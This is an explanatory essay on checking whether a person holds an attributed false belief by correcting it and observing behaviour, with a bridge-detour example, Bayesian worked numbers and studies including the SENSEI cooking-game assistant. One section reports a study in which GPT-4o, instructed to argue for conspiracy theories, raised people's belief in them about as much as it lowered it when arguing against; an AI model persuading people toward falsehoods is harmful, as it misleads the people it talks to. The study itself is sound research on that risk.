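# Testing whether a person holds an attributed false belief by correcting it and watching what they do

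## Why attributed beliefs are hard to check

Belief attribution means explaining what a person does by claiming that she takes something to be true. People do this often, and software now does it too. For example, a tutoring program guesses which rule a pupil has misunderstood, and a household robot guesses where someone thinks the milk is. These guesses can be wrong, and they are hard to check because nobody can observe a person's beliefs directly.

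A driver is on her way home. The direct road crosses a bridge, which is open, but she turns off before the river and takes the long way round. Her navigation system, which has a record of her route and the state of the roads, infers that she believes the bridge is closed.

Suppose a woman takes a long road every evening instead of crossing a bridge, and an observer infers that she falsely believes the bridge is closed. She may believe this, but she may also like the view from the long road, or have settled on the route years ago and not thought about it since. She may also be new to the area and never have heard of the bridge, in which case she has no opinion on whether it is open. She would drive the same route in each case, so even a month of recordings would not help much to show which explanation is right.

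The system's claim about her is an *attribution*, a claim by a machine or an observer that a particular person holds a particular belief. The belief is a *false belief*, something untrue that a person takes to be true. The view, habit and not having heard of the bridge are *rival explanations*, other ways to explain the same behaviour.

Ignorance, or having no view on the matter, is the alternative that people most easily mistake for a false belief. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026), a formal account of how one agent models another's mind, represents a person's beliefs as a graph. A false belief is a link to content that does not match the world, and if the person has no belief, there is no link. A driver who wrongly thinks the bridge is closed therefore has a belief to unlearn, unlike a newcomer who has no view on whether it is open.

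### One route, several minds

What a person does depends on what she believes, what she wants and what she is able to do, all at once. In shorthand:

action = plan(beliefs, goals, abilities)

An observer can see what a person does but not the beliefs, desires and temperament behind it, and different combinations of these can produce the same action. A driver who thinks the bridge is closed and wants to get home soon will take the long road. A driver who knows the bridge is open will take the same road if he wants to look at the river, or if he wants to get home but is too nervous to drive in the bridge's narrow lanes.

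One approach is to hold fixed most of the factors that could explain a person's behaviour and infer the rest. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) does this in a real navigation system. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer from behaviour what rewards a person seems to be after. The Google Maps version treats recorded trips as the product of travellers' preferences about things such as traffic, hills, safety and scenery. This raised the rate of exact matches with travellers' actual routes by about 16 per cent for cars and 24 per cent for two-wheelers. The model doesn't represent mistaken beliefs, so if a driver took a detour because she was wrong about a bridge, it would treat the detour as a preference for the longer route or as noise. Even when beliefs are left out, the answer is not unique. Several reward functions can produce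 the same routes, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote, so the methods have to add a constraint to settle on one.

Letting beliefs vary as well makes the model more realistic but its answer less definite. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and weakness for temptation together, and tests it on a case much like the driver's. On a small grid map, a character walks to a vegetarian cafe by the longer of two paths. The short path passes a doughnut shop, and the long one passes a noodle shop that is closed. She may be avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have set out for noodles, falsely believing the shop was open, and settled for the cafe when she found it closed.

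Human judges also looked at this path, and the explanation they favoured depended on what they knew beforehand. In one experiment, the judges knew that the character had accurate information, and they had already watched her choose the cafe. They rated avoidance of temptation highest, above alternatives such as a liking for long walks. In another experiment, 40 judges without this background wrote their own explanations of the same path, and they favoured false beliefs and plain preferences over temptation.

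(The program also shows how easily ignorance slides into false belief. It codes "does not know that the doughnut shop is open" as giving that less than a 15 per cent chance, which is closer to thinking the shop is shut.)

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation still can't work out her goals from that knowledge alone. The paper calls whatever turns a person's goals into behaviour her planner. For any behaviour and any goals, some planner leads from those goals to that behaviour, because one possible planner produces the behaviour regardless of the goals.

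That planner is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem either, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit the person's behavior. In one, the person wants nothing and acts anyway. In another, she wants exactly what she does at the moment she does it. In a third, she wants the reverse of everything she does and always picks what she likes least. They argue at length that the sensible reading of a human being is more complicated than these, but they do not prove it and label it a conjecture.

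The theorem is about goals. False beliefs come into it only as one ingredient of the planner, next to forgetfulness and poor planning, so it does not show that an observer who already knows the driver's goals could learn nothing about her beliefs. For beliefs themselves there is an older result from economics, which Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, sets out. Economists often model a choice under uncertainty as a comparison of sums. For each way the world might turn out, multiply the probability the person gives it by the value she puts on what she would get there, then add up. Only the products matter. A person with beliefs p and values u will therefore make all the same choices as a person with different beliefs q, so long as the second person's values are

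u′(s) = u(s) × p(s) / q(s)

in every state of the world s. Even a complete list of her choices between bets would not separate the two.

Tsakas's running example is a woman whose husband is paralysed by a nerve disease and may recover within the year. She is exactly indifferent to buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must put his chance of recovery at 90 per cent. But she may well value money more if he recovers and can enjoy it with her. If it is worth three times as much to her in that case, the same indifference implies a chance of 75 per cent. Economists have mostly dealt with this problem by assuming that the value of money does not depend on the outcome. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory, admitted in a letter that the problem was serious and that he was willing to live with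 it until there was a better solution.

### What researchers use in place of ground truth

Scoring an attribution against ground truth would require an independent record of what the person believes, and no such record exists for the driver.

The obvious substitute is to ask the driver what she believes, and with a bridge this may work well enough. But people can answer a question even if they had no belief about it beforehand. In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, Graham (2022) put factual questions to the same people on two occasions and looked at those who had first said they were 100 per cent certain of something false. On the second occasion, they gave the falsehood a probability of about 0.75 on average, while people who had been equally certain of a correct answer stayed at about 0.95. The instability was similar for heated subjects, such as vaccine side effects, and for falsehoods in which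 nobody has a stake, such as electrons being larger than atoms. Graham interprets most of these confident wrong answers as "miseducated" guesses, which people work out on the spot from half-relevant things that come to mind. At middling and low certainty, he thinks they are guessing almost blind. Some of the instability comes from the measurement, since a short exercise in how to use the certainty scale made the wrong answers about 40 per cent more stable. Still, even a sincere answer doesn't show that the belief led to the act. A driver asked "is the bridge open?" might remember some roadworks and answer "closed", and mean it, although the thought had played no part in her turning off.

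Another substitute is the judgement of people who watch. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs*, built a system that follows filmed people as they move cups and cartons about. In one pair of clips, a man reaches for a milk carton that somebody else has emptied. If he did not see that happen, the system infers a false belief and picks out another carton to hand him. If he did see it, the system infers that he wants to throw the empty one away. On single-camera footage, the system's answers to questions about false beliefs matched an annotation of the film 93 per cent of the time, but apparently nobody asked the man what he believed. The system applies the rule that people go on believing what they last saw until they learn otherwise. An annotator would most likely apply the same rule, so both would be wrong about somebody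 who had forgotten where the cup was.

Observers can agree closely on which beliefs to attribute to a person even when those attributions are not the ones most likely to be true. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) showed 41 people a player hunting for keys in boxes on a grid map, and had them rank three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to make each one. Rankings from one half of the group correlated at 0.94 with rankings from the other half, where 1 is perfect agreement. The rankings correlated only weakly (0.36) with how likely the statements were to be true, but strongly (0.81) with how well the beliefs would explain the player's latest moves. For example, when a player walks to box 1, "she thinks there is a blue key in box 1" seems a better thing to say than "she believes box 2 is empty", even if the second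 statement is almost certainly true.

The low figure for truth should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers had picked only plausible statements, which left truth little room to make a difference, and the instructions asked for whatever felt most natural to say. "Probable truth" was also a computer model's estimate from the player's moves, not a comparison with the beliefs the designers had given the player. The observers may therefore have been good judges of truth, but their agreement is not evidence that they were. Armstrong and Mindermann offer a reason to expect agreement anyway: behaviour alone cannot single out one explanation, so people who converge on one must share assumptions about what others want and how sensibly they pursue it, and they cannot have learned those assumptions from watching. A panel that unanimously thought the driver mistaken about the bridge might share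 only the assumption that drivers want to get home fast. Evans and colleagues, who used human judges as their own standard, ended by calling for alternatives.

The remaining substitute replaces the person with a simulated agent, a program whose designers set its beliefs, so the ground truth is in the code. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) has a very small example, in which a box labeled as candy holds a pencil. One line of the program gives a friend the belief that the box holds candy, another has the friend choose the guess most likely to be right given that belief, and the program outputs "candy". Anyone who attributes that belief to the friend can confirm they are right by reading the line that sets it.

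*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) does the same for household stories about two characters, Alice and Bob, with written rules for how their beliefs change. Moving an object doesn't change the belief of someone who is out of the room. A message can create a false belief, but if it conflicts with what a character sees directly in the same exchange, the character believes what they saw. If Bob completely searches the place where he thought the object was without finding it, he no longer has a belief about where it is, but he doesn't conclude that it is gone. Together, rules like these form an update rule, which determines how a person or a simulated agent revises a belief on receiving new information.

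A record does not settle every attribution, because it may not cover the point in question. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025), which scores language models on their reading of people's mental states in dialogue, uses a separate category of "unsupported beliefs" for claims that its record neither confirms nor contradicts. The larger gap is between simulated agents and people, because designers write both a simulated agent's belief and the step from that belief to the act, while for the driver that step is what is in doubt.

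### Telling her that the bridge is open

A fourth way is to intervene. A *correction* is a message that gives the person the true information on the point she is thought to have wrong. The *correction test* is to give her the correction and check whether her behaviour changes in the way predicted beforehand from the attribution. In this example, the navigation system would display a notice that the bridge is open. If she had been avoiding the bridge because she thought it was closed, trusts the notice, and still wants to get home quickly, she should cross it tomorrow. If she has been going round for the view, the notice gives her no reason to change her route.

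Economists have reached something similar in theoretical work. Tsakas notes that the main axiomatic approaches to separating beliefs from values all rely on the person's beliefs changing at some point. The closest of these to a correction test is in *Bayesian Identification*, where Lu (2019) shows that an analyst can recover both beliefs and values by comparing choices under two information treatments, one strictly more informative than the other. Lu's method uses how often people choose each option under each treatment, so it may need a great many observations, and a navigation system with one driver and one notice has far fewer.

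Someone who doesn't use a bridge may falsely believe it is closed, or may be a newcomer who has never heard of it. Either person may start crossing after reading a notice that the bridge is open. How strongly a change of route supports attributing the false belief therefore depends on how likely that change was under each rival explanation.

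## The logic of the correction test

The prediction that the driver will cross the bridge after reading the notice relies on four things:

1. She believes that the bridge is closed.
2. She understands the notice and accepts it.
3. Her belief about the bridge is what keeps her on the long road.
4. She is free to take another route.

If all four are true, she should cross. If she takes the long road again, at least one of them was false, but her route doesn't show which. When the predicted change doesn't appear (a null result), the attribution may have been mistaken, or it may have been correct and at least one of the others was false.

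### Why nothing might change

Economists run into this ambiguity when they give people a fact during a survey and see what they revise. Fuster and Zafar (2022), in *Survey Experiments on Economic Expectations*, give the example of a student forecasting what she will earn with a particular degree. A researcher who suspects she is wrong about what graduates earn on average can show her the true figure and ask for her forecast again. If the forecast stays the same, she may never have based it on average earnings, or she may have known the average already. To tell these apart, Fuster and Zafar recommend asking her what she thinks the average is before showing it to her. They add in a footnote that she may instead be wrong about the average but not believe the researcher's figure. In 2022 they thought nobody had studied this last possibility systematically.

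Correcting a belief has little effect if the belief was already right. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) gives an example with simulated agents that choose among 24 places, where each agent believes at most five are closed. Setting the agents' beliefs about the alternative places to "open" changed little, because the agents already believed most of them were open.

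The driver may also be wrong about the bridge and not believe the notice after reading it. This is *persuasion resistance*, which means not accepting a correction for reasons such as distrust of the source or attachment to the belief.

A person can hold a false belief that has no effect on what she is doing. *MindHelper* (2026) describes a household robot designed around this possibility. In one scene, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot stays silent while his mistake makes no difference to him, and steps in only when he can't find the apple. If the robot had corrected him earlier, his behaviour might not have changed, even though the robot was right about his false belief.

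Minneapolis had something close to a large-scale null result, apparently with no false belief behind it. The I-35W bridge over the Mississippi collapsed on August 1, 2007. When its replacement opened, drivers did not return to their old pattern of routes, although traffic models had predicted they would. *Responding to the Unexpected* (2010), a research summary from the Minnesota Department of Transportation, attributes this either to traumatic associations with the site or to drivers having got used to their new routes. David Levinson, who led the research, also mentions habit in the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Detour*, and adds that for some people the new route may have been about as good.

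These explanations were offered after the fact, and the summary does not separate them. Still, few commuters are likely to have thought that a new ten-lane bridge in the middle of their city was closed. Someone who saw only their detours might have attributed that belief to them, but a notice about the reopening would probably have changed few routes.

Finally, people may accept a correction but be unable to act on it. Fuster and Zafar describe an experiment by the economist Robert Jensen with eighth-graders in the Dominican Republic, who underestimated how much more they would earn if they finished secondary school. Jensen gave some of them the measured figures. Four to six months later, these students expected schooling to pay more than they had before, and over the next four years they completed 0.2 to 0.3 more years of school than a comparison group. But the increase appeared only among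 students from better-off households. Anyone who judged the poorer students' beliefs by how long they stayed in school would have concluded, perhaps wrongly, that they had held no false belief.

### How much a result should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a switch or a null result should move the observer. Take the probability of an explanation before the test, multiply it by how likely the result was if that explanation is true, and divide by how likely the result was overall:

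P(false belief | switch) = P(switch | false belief) × P(false belief) / P(switch)

All the numbers in the following example are invented.

| Why she takes the long road | Probability before the notice | Chance that she switches after it |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks the bridge is closed | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| She likes the view | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Habit | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The overall probability that she switches is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.385. The false-belief case contributes 0.35 of this, so if she switches, the probability that she held the false belief rises from 0.5 to 0.35 / 0.385, or about 0.91.

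If she doesn't switch, the same sum uses the chances of her staying on the long road: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.615. False belief contributes 0.15, so its probability falls to about 0.24. The view is now the most likely explanation, at about 0.46.

The 0.7 already allows for some of the reasons she might keep to the long road even if the attribution is correct. For example, there might be an 80 per cent chance that she accepts the notice and a 7 in 8 chance that nothing else keeps her on that road, which gives 0.8 × 7/8 = 0.7.

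The table compares reasons for her route, so a woman who thinks the bridge is closed but would go round for the view anyway belongs in the second row. A null result is therefore evidence against the claim that the belief explains her route, but much weaker evidence that she lacks the belief.

Now suppose she distrusts the navigation system, perhaps because it once sent her down a flooded lane, so her chance of switching if she thinks the bridge is closed is only 0.3. If she stays on the long road, the probability that she holds the false belief falls only from 0.5 to about 0.43. A switch would still raise it to about 0.81, because drivers who take the long road for the view or out of habit remain unlikely to cross the bridge. Distrust therefore removes most of the evidential value of a null result, but much less of the value of a positive one.

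A notice can also be too effective. Suppose it fills the screen and beeps until the driver turns towards the bridge, so that half of the drivers who chose their route for the scenery or out of habit also switch. If drivers with the false belief still switch with probability 0.7, a switch raises the probability that the driver held the false belief only to about 0.58.

| Version of the example | False belief if she switches | False belief if she doesn't |
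|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| She distrusts the notice | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| The notice is very pressing | 0.58 | 0.38 |

In each row, the strength of the evidence from a switch depends on the ratio between the two chances of switching. In the original version, a driver with the false belief has a 70 per cent chance of switching, while the other drivers have a 7 per cent chance on average. That ratio is ten to one, and since the odds were even beforehand, the odds that a driver who switches held the false belief are also ten to one. With the pressing notice, the ratio is only 70 to 50, so a switch is weak evidence of the false belief.

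Philosophers of science call an intervention "soft" if it influences something without fixing its value, as a notice does when the driver may or may not believe it. They call it "fat-handed" if it changes several things at once, as the beeping notice does when it alters her view of the bridge and also makes her want the noise to stop. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that psychological interventions are likely to be both, and that researchers lack the conceptual tools to infer causes from them. The calculation suggests a less bleak conclusion for the driver, since even the beeping notice changes the probability a little. But an observer can make that calculation only by knowing roughly how many scenic drivers would obey a beep, which can't be learned from one driver's record.

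Economists face the fat-handed problem when they use a message to study how beliefs affect choices. Instrumental-variable estimation, their usual method, requires the message to affect the choice only through the belief in question. Fuster and Zafar warn that this requirement is hard to satisfy for economic news. For example, people who learn about recent inflation may also revise their expectations about other parts of the economy, and change their spending for that reason.

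Five evenings of watching the driver may amount to little more than one test, because if she disbelieved the notice on Monday, she will most likely disbelieve it on Tuesday too. If she stays on the long road all five evenings, an observer who treats each evening as a separate test, with the original numbers, will calculate a probability of false belief below half a per cent, which may be too low. A second notice from a source she trusts would add more evidence than another week of recordings.

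### False belief or no belief

The calculation leaves out the newcomer, who may also start crossing after the notice. Suppose the 0.5 for false belief should have been split into 0.3 for false belief and 0.2 for ignorance, each with a 0.7 chance of a switch. After a switch, the probability of false belief rises to about 0.55 and that of ignorance to about 0.36, but the odds between them stay at three to two. Observing more switches won't change those odds as long as both explanations predict a switch equally well.

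This is easy to overlook when designing an experiment. *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (2026), a study of help for players of a cooking game, induced several of its "misconceptions" by withholding information, such as the fact that players had to pick up tomatoes with special care. That is closer to ignorance than to false belief, and telling players the fact should help whether they are unaware of it or believe something false.

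Telling the two apart takes a further observation for which they make different predictions, such as whether the driver ever warned a friend off the bridge. Someone who thinks the bridge is closed might well do so, while someone who has never heard of it can't. If the probability of such a warning is 0.6 given the false belief and 0.02 given any of the other explanations (these numbers are also invented), then a warning and a switch together raise the probability of the false belief to about 0.97. The warning has to come before the notice, because afterwards she has no reason to give one.

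Another way is to send a different message first. The navigation system could show the bridge on the map without mentioning whether it is open. The newcomer would learn that the bridge exists and may try it, but the woman who thinks it is closed would learn nothing new. Experiments with matched and mismatched corrections in arithmetic teaching are similar in that the diagnosis has to predict which message will work.

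One drawback of simply asking her whether the bridge is open is that her answer may be a guess, like many of the confident wrong answers that Graham studied. *Misinformed?*, a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, estimates that the misperceptions people report in surveys are four times more likely to be uncertain guesses than firmly held beliefs.

The other drawback is that the question may change what she does. Fuster and Zafar point out that asking people about a fact can lead them to take it into account when they otherwise wouldn't. Measuring this effect requires three groups: one that researchers leave alone, one that they only question, and one that they question and then inform. If drivers in the second group start trying the bridge, the question causes some of the switching that would otherwise be attributed to the notice.

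### Why a switch doesn't show that she was wrong

Suppose the bridge really is closed and the navigation system's data are out of date. The driver trusts the notice that the bridge is open, turns towards the river and meets a barrier. Until then, she does exactly what the observer predicted from the attribution, so the observer would be right to raise the probability that she had thought the bridge was closed. But that belief was true, and the "correction" replaced it with a false one.

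A change in behaviour is evidence that the person believed the message, whether or not the message was true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a language model instructed to argue for or against the theory. In the study that used the standard version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against it. The two shifts did not differ significantly in size, although an automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories as false.

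The study measured what people said they believed, and the researchers chose people who were unsure and so had room to move in either direction. Committed believers might respond differently. But a 12-point shift after a conversation does not by itself show whether a participant moved towards the truth or away from it.

The correction test can support the claim that a person held a certain belief, but someone has to establish separately that the belief was false. For a belief about a bridge, checking a traffic camera is enough. Where experts disagree, an observer may be able to show that people change their behaviour after hearing a message without being justified in calling the message a correction.

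### One driver and many drivers

Once the driver has read the notice, nobody can find out what she would have done that evening without it. Taking the notice back and repeating the evening wouldn't help, because she would remember what she had read.

Contradicting it later would not return her to her original level of belief. In the GPT-4o study, Costello and colleagues had the model argue for a theory, then rebut its own false claims in a second conversation. Participants ended up 3.2 points below their starting level of belief, so the second conversation evidently did more than cancel the effect of the first.

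Researchers can instead compare the driver's evenings before and after the notice. This holds constant much that differs between people, such as how much she likes the river and how nervous she is on bridges. Fuster and Zafar give this as a reason for measuring a person's choices before and after a message within a single survey, since tastes are unlikely to change in so short a time. More can change over a week of driving. If roadworks near the bridge end on the day of the notice, the driver may start crossing for that reason instead.

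Asking people the same question twice can bias the results. Some may give the answer they think the researcher wants, which exaggerates the effect of the information. Others may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which hides the effect. Fuster and Zafar expect the first bias to be modest in most surveys. They also cite an experiment that randomly assigned people to answer once or twice and found no significant difference in how much they revised their expectations. They want more such comparisons.

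The alternative is a *control group*, comparable people who get no correction or a different message, so that researchers can subtract the change that has other causes. Suppose 40 of 100 drivers who get the notice start using the bridge, while 10 of 100 similar drivers switch without it (invented numbers again). The notice then accounts for the difference of 30 drivers. The end of the roadworks can't explain that difference, because it affected both groups.

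But nobody can tell which of the 40 switched because of the notice. If the two groups are alike, about 10 of the 40 would have switched anyway, or fewer if the notice put some drivers off. So if the observer knows nothing else about a driver who switched, the chance that the notice caused the switch is at least three in four. That may be enough to decide whether to send the notice to everyone, but it is weaker support for a claim about a particular driver, who may differ from the others in relevant ways. Eronen raises the same objection to psychology in general, arguing that holding other causes fixed seems realistic only for groups, and that findings about groups do not justify conclusions about what causes what in an individual.

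The choice of control group also affects what researchers learn. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot tried to persuade people out of misconceptions about money, and these conversations changed their beliefs. One comparison group discussed the misconception with a chatbot that didn't try to correct it, and another only put their belief into words. Neither group changed its beliefs detectably more than people who got a distractor, so the effect doesn't seem to come from just chatting with a machine or thinking the matter over.

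The persuasive conversations also had a larger effect on people who held the misconception more strongly. We would expect this if the attribution of false belief is correct, since people who are more wrong have more to correct. But their ratings also had more room to drop on the scale, which could also make the effect larger.

Averages can mislead in the other direction too, by hiding changes that did take place. Suppose a notice puts the bridge route at 20 minutes. Half of the drivers had thought it took 10 minutes and half had thought 30. If they all accept the notice, every one of them changes her mind, and the average belief is 20 minutes before and after. Fuster and Zafar describe the usual solution, which is to relate each person's revision to the gap between the message and what she thought before. A simple version of the update rule is

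new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × message

where w is the weight she gives the message, from 0 if she ignores it to 1 if she adopts it completely. The drivers who had thought 10 minutes have a gap of +10 and revise by +10, and those who had thought 30 have a gap of −10 and revise by −10, so w is 1 for both. In theory, w should be smaller for people who were more certain beforehand and larger for messages that seem more precise.

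An experiment can combine both kinds of comparison by following each driver over several weeks and sending the notices on randomly chosen dates. Each driver's behavior after the notice can then be compared with her behavior before it, and the drivers still waiting for a notice show what else is changing on the roads.

### When there is nothing to correct

The test requires something true to tell the person, and many of the principles and values that guide people's behaviour have no agreed correction. The driver may think a quiet hour alone in the car is worth more than an early supper. An observer might correctly attribute this view to her but couldn't test the attribution by correcting her, because she hasn't got anything wrong.

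The economists' experiments work because they separate facts from tastes. When a student chooses a degree, a researcher can show her what graduates in each subject earn. Fuster and Zafar model her liking for history over accounting as a taste, and assume it will stay the same while her beliefs about earnings change.

People often hold a factual belief alongside a value, and the test can be applied to that belief. If the driver avoids the bridge because she thinks its owner underpays the toll collectors, someone can show her the pay scales. If she then starts crossing, that is some evidence that she had been wrong about the pay and that it mattered to her. If she keeps avoiding the bridge, she may think the true figure is still too low, and people will disagree about whether that is a mistake.

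An observer could also give her an argument about fair wages and see whether she changes her route. But a change would show only that the argument persuaded her. A good argument for the opposite view might have persuaded her just as much, and no observation, such as traffic camera footage, could show which argument was the correction.

### Fixing the prediction in advance

With four conditions to choose from, an observer who has seen the result can always reconcile it with the attributed belief. If the driver crosses, the observer concludes that she had the false belief. If she doesn't, the observer can still say that she had it but distrusted the notice, or had promised a lift to a colleague who lives on the long road. Each of these explanations might be true, but an observer who is free to choose one after seeing the result hasn't tested whether she had the belief.

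With the invented numbers, an observer can use this freedom to cancel the effect of a null result. Under the original 0.7, a null result lowers the probability of false belief to 0.24. If the observer then decides that she must have distrusted the system and replaces the 0.7 with 0.3, the probability is 0.43. If he replaces it with 0.07, the average for the other drivers, the probability is 0.5, the same as before the test. He may have good reasons to expect distrust, but he needs to write them down before the notice goes out and accept that a lower number also makes a switch weaker evidence of a false belief.

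Researchers often register their predictions and planned analyses before collecting data, and they can label any later analyses as post hoc. Costello and colleagues do this for several of their results. In their first study, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, the average shifts for and against the conspiracy theories were about the same size. But across the whole distribution, 16 per cent of the people whom the model argued out of a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those whom it argued into one. They label this comparison post hoc, so readers know to treat it as a hypothesis to test on new participants.

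A prediction should also include what will stay the same. If the driver thought the bridge was closed, the notice should change her route home but not her choice of supermarket or her Sunday drives along the river. If she starts following every suggestion on the screen, she has probably just become more obedient to the navigation system. The notice should also make no difference to drivers who were already using the bridge. If their behaviour changes, the notice is doing something other than correcting a false belief.

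On February 5 and 6, 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time, and many commuters had to find other routes. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to follow individual commuters and found that some kept to their new routes after the strike. On its own, this might mean that they had been wrong about which route was best, or that they had formed a new habit.

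But the lasting changes were larger in areas where the Tube map is more distorted. An earlier study that Larcom and colleagues cite found a correlation of only 0.22 between distances on the map and real distances. If the map had given commuters false impressions, those in the most distorted areas had the most to learn from the strike. Habit gives no reason to expect that pattern, and Larcom and colleagues add that the two-day strike was probably too short for new habits to form. Habit is a much better explanation in Minneapolis, where drivers had over a year to get used to their detours.

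The strike was still a fat-handed intervention, because commuters who tried a new route learned how crowded the trains were and whether the route passed a good place for breakfast, as well as how far it was. Some may never have considered the new route before, which would be ignorance rather than a false belief. The pattern supports the claim that mistaken impressions of distance kept a number of commuters on slower routes, but it doesn't identify any individual commuter who had them.

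For the driver, a usable prediction might be that she will cross the bridge on at least three of the next five working evenings and still take the long road on Sunday afternoon. Before the notice appears on her screen, the observer should also state what they will conclude if the prediction is wrong.

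## An assistant that diagnoses players' misconceptions in a cooking game

SENSEI, the assistant in *Fix the Mind, Not the Move*, comes close to running a correction test on real people. Someone plays a cooking game, and SENSEI infers from her moves which facts about the game she is missing or has wrong. She then reads advice on those points and plays again. The researchers, at the University of Southern California, chose beforehand what each player would be missing, so they could score SENSEI's inferences against that record instead of other people's guesses.

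The game is a one-player version of Overcooked. The player puts two onions and a tomato into a pot, cooks the soup, puts it on a dish and carries it to a serving counter. Doors open onto shortcuts to the ingredients. Tomatoes and dishes are delicate, so the player has to pick them up with a "careful" action.

### From moves to advice

SENSEI starts from an expert's understanding of the game, written in a planning language called PDDL. Each rule has its own block of text. A block for an action lists what must be true before the action and what the action changes, and another block lists each object's kind. Overcooked has 51 of these blocks.

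A planning program can read the rules and work out the cheapest sequence of moves. If someone changes a rule, the program works out what a player who believed the changed version would do. SENSEI has to go the other way, from the moves to the changed rule:

1. A pretrained model for computer code turns each rule, the expert's moves and the player's moves into lists of numbers.
2. For each rule, a small neural network uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the player has the rule wrong. If the estimate goes above 0.5 at any point in the game, SENSEI flags the rule.
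3. For each flagged rule, another network alters the expert's version to predict the player's version, and a decoder writes the result out in the planning language.
4. The difference between the two versions becomes advice.

In a breakfast version of the task, a player might season an omelette with sugar. SENSEI should then flag the list of objects as the part she has wrong, predict that she has salt and sugar swapped, and tell her which is which. The diagnosis "she thinks the sugar is salt" is specific enough to test, unlike "she is wrong about the objects", because it predicts that she will reach for the sugar the next time she wants salt.

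The researchers trained the networks on simulated players, made by altering the expert's rules in three ways. Swapping the labels on objects produces a player who thinks the sugar is salt. Deleting a bad consequence produces one who doesn't know that a metal brush scratches the pan. Giving an action a penalty of 10,000 produces one who can't crack an egg, because the planning program will choose almost any plan that avoids that action.

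Rewriting rules in this way can represent different states of mind identically. A rule for the metal brush that omits scratches fits both a player who has never thought about scratches and one who is convinced that the brush is safe. An enormous cost for cracking eggs could mean that the player can't do it or hates doing it. Only five of the 31 simulated misconceptions swap the identities of objects, an error that ignorance alone can't explain.

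SENSEI also assumes that players act sensibly on the rules as they understand them. If a player knows the rules but clicks on the wrong thing, the system can only explain the click as a misunderstanding of a rule.

### Scores on simulated players

Each simulated player in the training data had one misconception, and each player in the test data had two or three. To prepare SENSEI for this, the researchers blended the numbers for two players' moves and trained the flagging network to find both players' errors. Without this blending, the share of misconceptions that SENSEI found in the breakfast task fell from 0.762 to 0.221.

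That share is called recall. Here it is the proportion of real errors for which SENSEI flags the right rule and also predicts the player's version of it correctly. Precision is the proportion of flags that are correct in the same sense. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. One baseline flagged rules at random at every step and ended up flagging nearly all of them. In Overcooked, its recall was 0.925 and its precision was 0.036. The ordinary average of the two is 0.48, which looks respectable, but the F1 is 0.069.

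The researchers tested SENSEI in three domains. The third, Rover, is about a planetary vehicle that collects samples and transmits its findings. The researchers also gave the same task to three general language models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3.

| Domain | SENSEI's recall | SENSEI's precision | SENSEI's F1 | Best language model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 0.762 | 0.663 | 0.709 | 0.126 |
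| Overcooked | 0.828 | 0.646 | 0.726 | 0.076 |
| Rover | 0.727 | 0.457 | 0.561 | 0 |

The language models did badly mainly because they picked the wrong rules. Even when the researchers marked them more leniently, by whether they correctly explained the misconception in plain English, the best F1 in any domain was only 0.193.

The comparison favours SENSEI, though. It was trained on all of these misconceptions, though not in combination, while the language models got no examples. They also had to consider all 51 rules of Overcooked, only seven of which ever contained an error. Another baseline chose at random among the rules that had been wrong in the training data, without using the player's moves to choose, and reached an F1 of 0.462. Much of SENSEI's lead therefore seems to come from having a short list of possible mistakes from its training. Someone watching the driver who avoids the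 bridge has no such list. Newer language models may also do better than these three.

### Twenty players with something missing

For the human study, the researchers recruited 20 people aged 20 to 30 and divided them into four groups of five. Everyone followed the same tutorial, which covered opening unlocked doors, picking things up, cooking and serving. The researchers then gave each group two gaps in their knowledge by withholding instructions or altering the game. For example, some players came to a locked door without knowing that pressing the "a" key in front of it would open it.

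Each person played once, read SENSEI's advice on a screen and played again. The researchers measured improvement by comparing the player's steps with an expert's. They divided the number of steps that appear in both plans by the number that appear in either. A player who takes eight of an expert's ten steps and adds two of her own would score 8/12, or 0.67.

| Group | What the players lacked | Recall | Precision | Overlap before | Overlap after |
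|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How to open the tomato door and the dish door | 0.900 | 0.533 | 0.711 | 0.806 |
| 2 | How to open the dish door; that tomatoes are delicate | 0.800 | 0.466 | 0.759 | 0.824 |
| 3 | That tomatoes and dishes are delicate | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.805 | 0.932 |
| 4 | How to open the onion door; where the serving counter is | 0.900 | 0.640 | 0.666 | 0.819 |
| All | | 0.895 | 0.555 | 0.736 | 0.844 |

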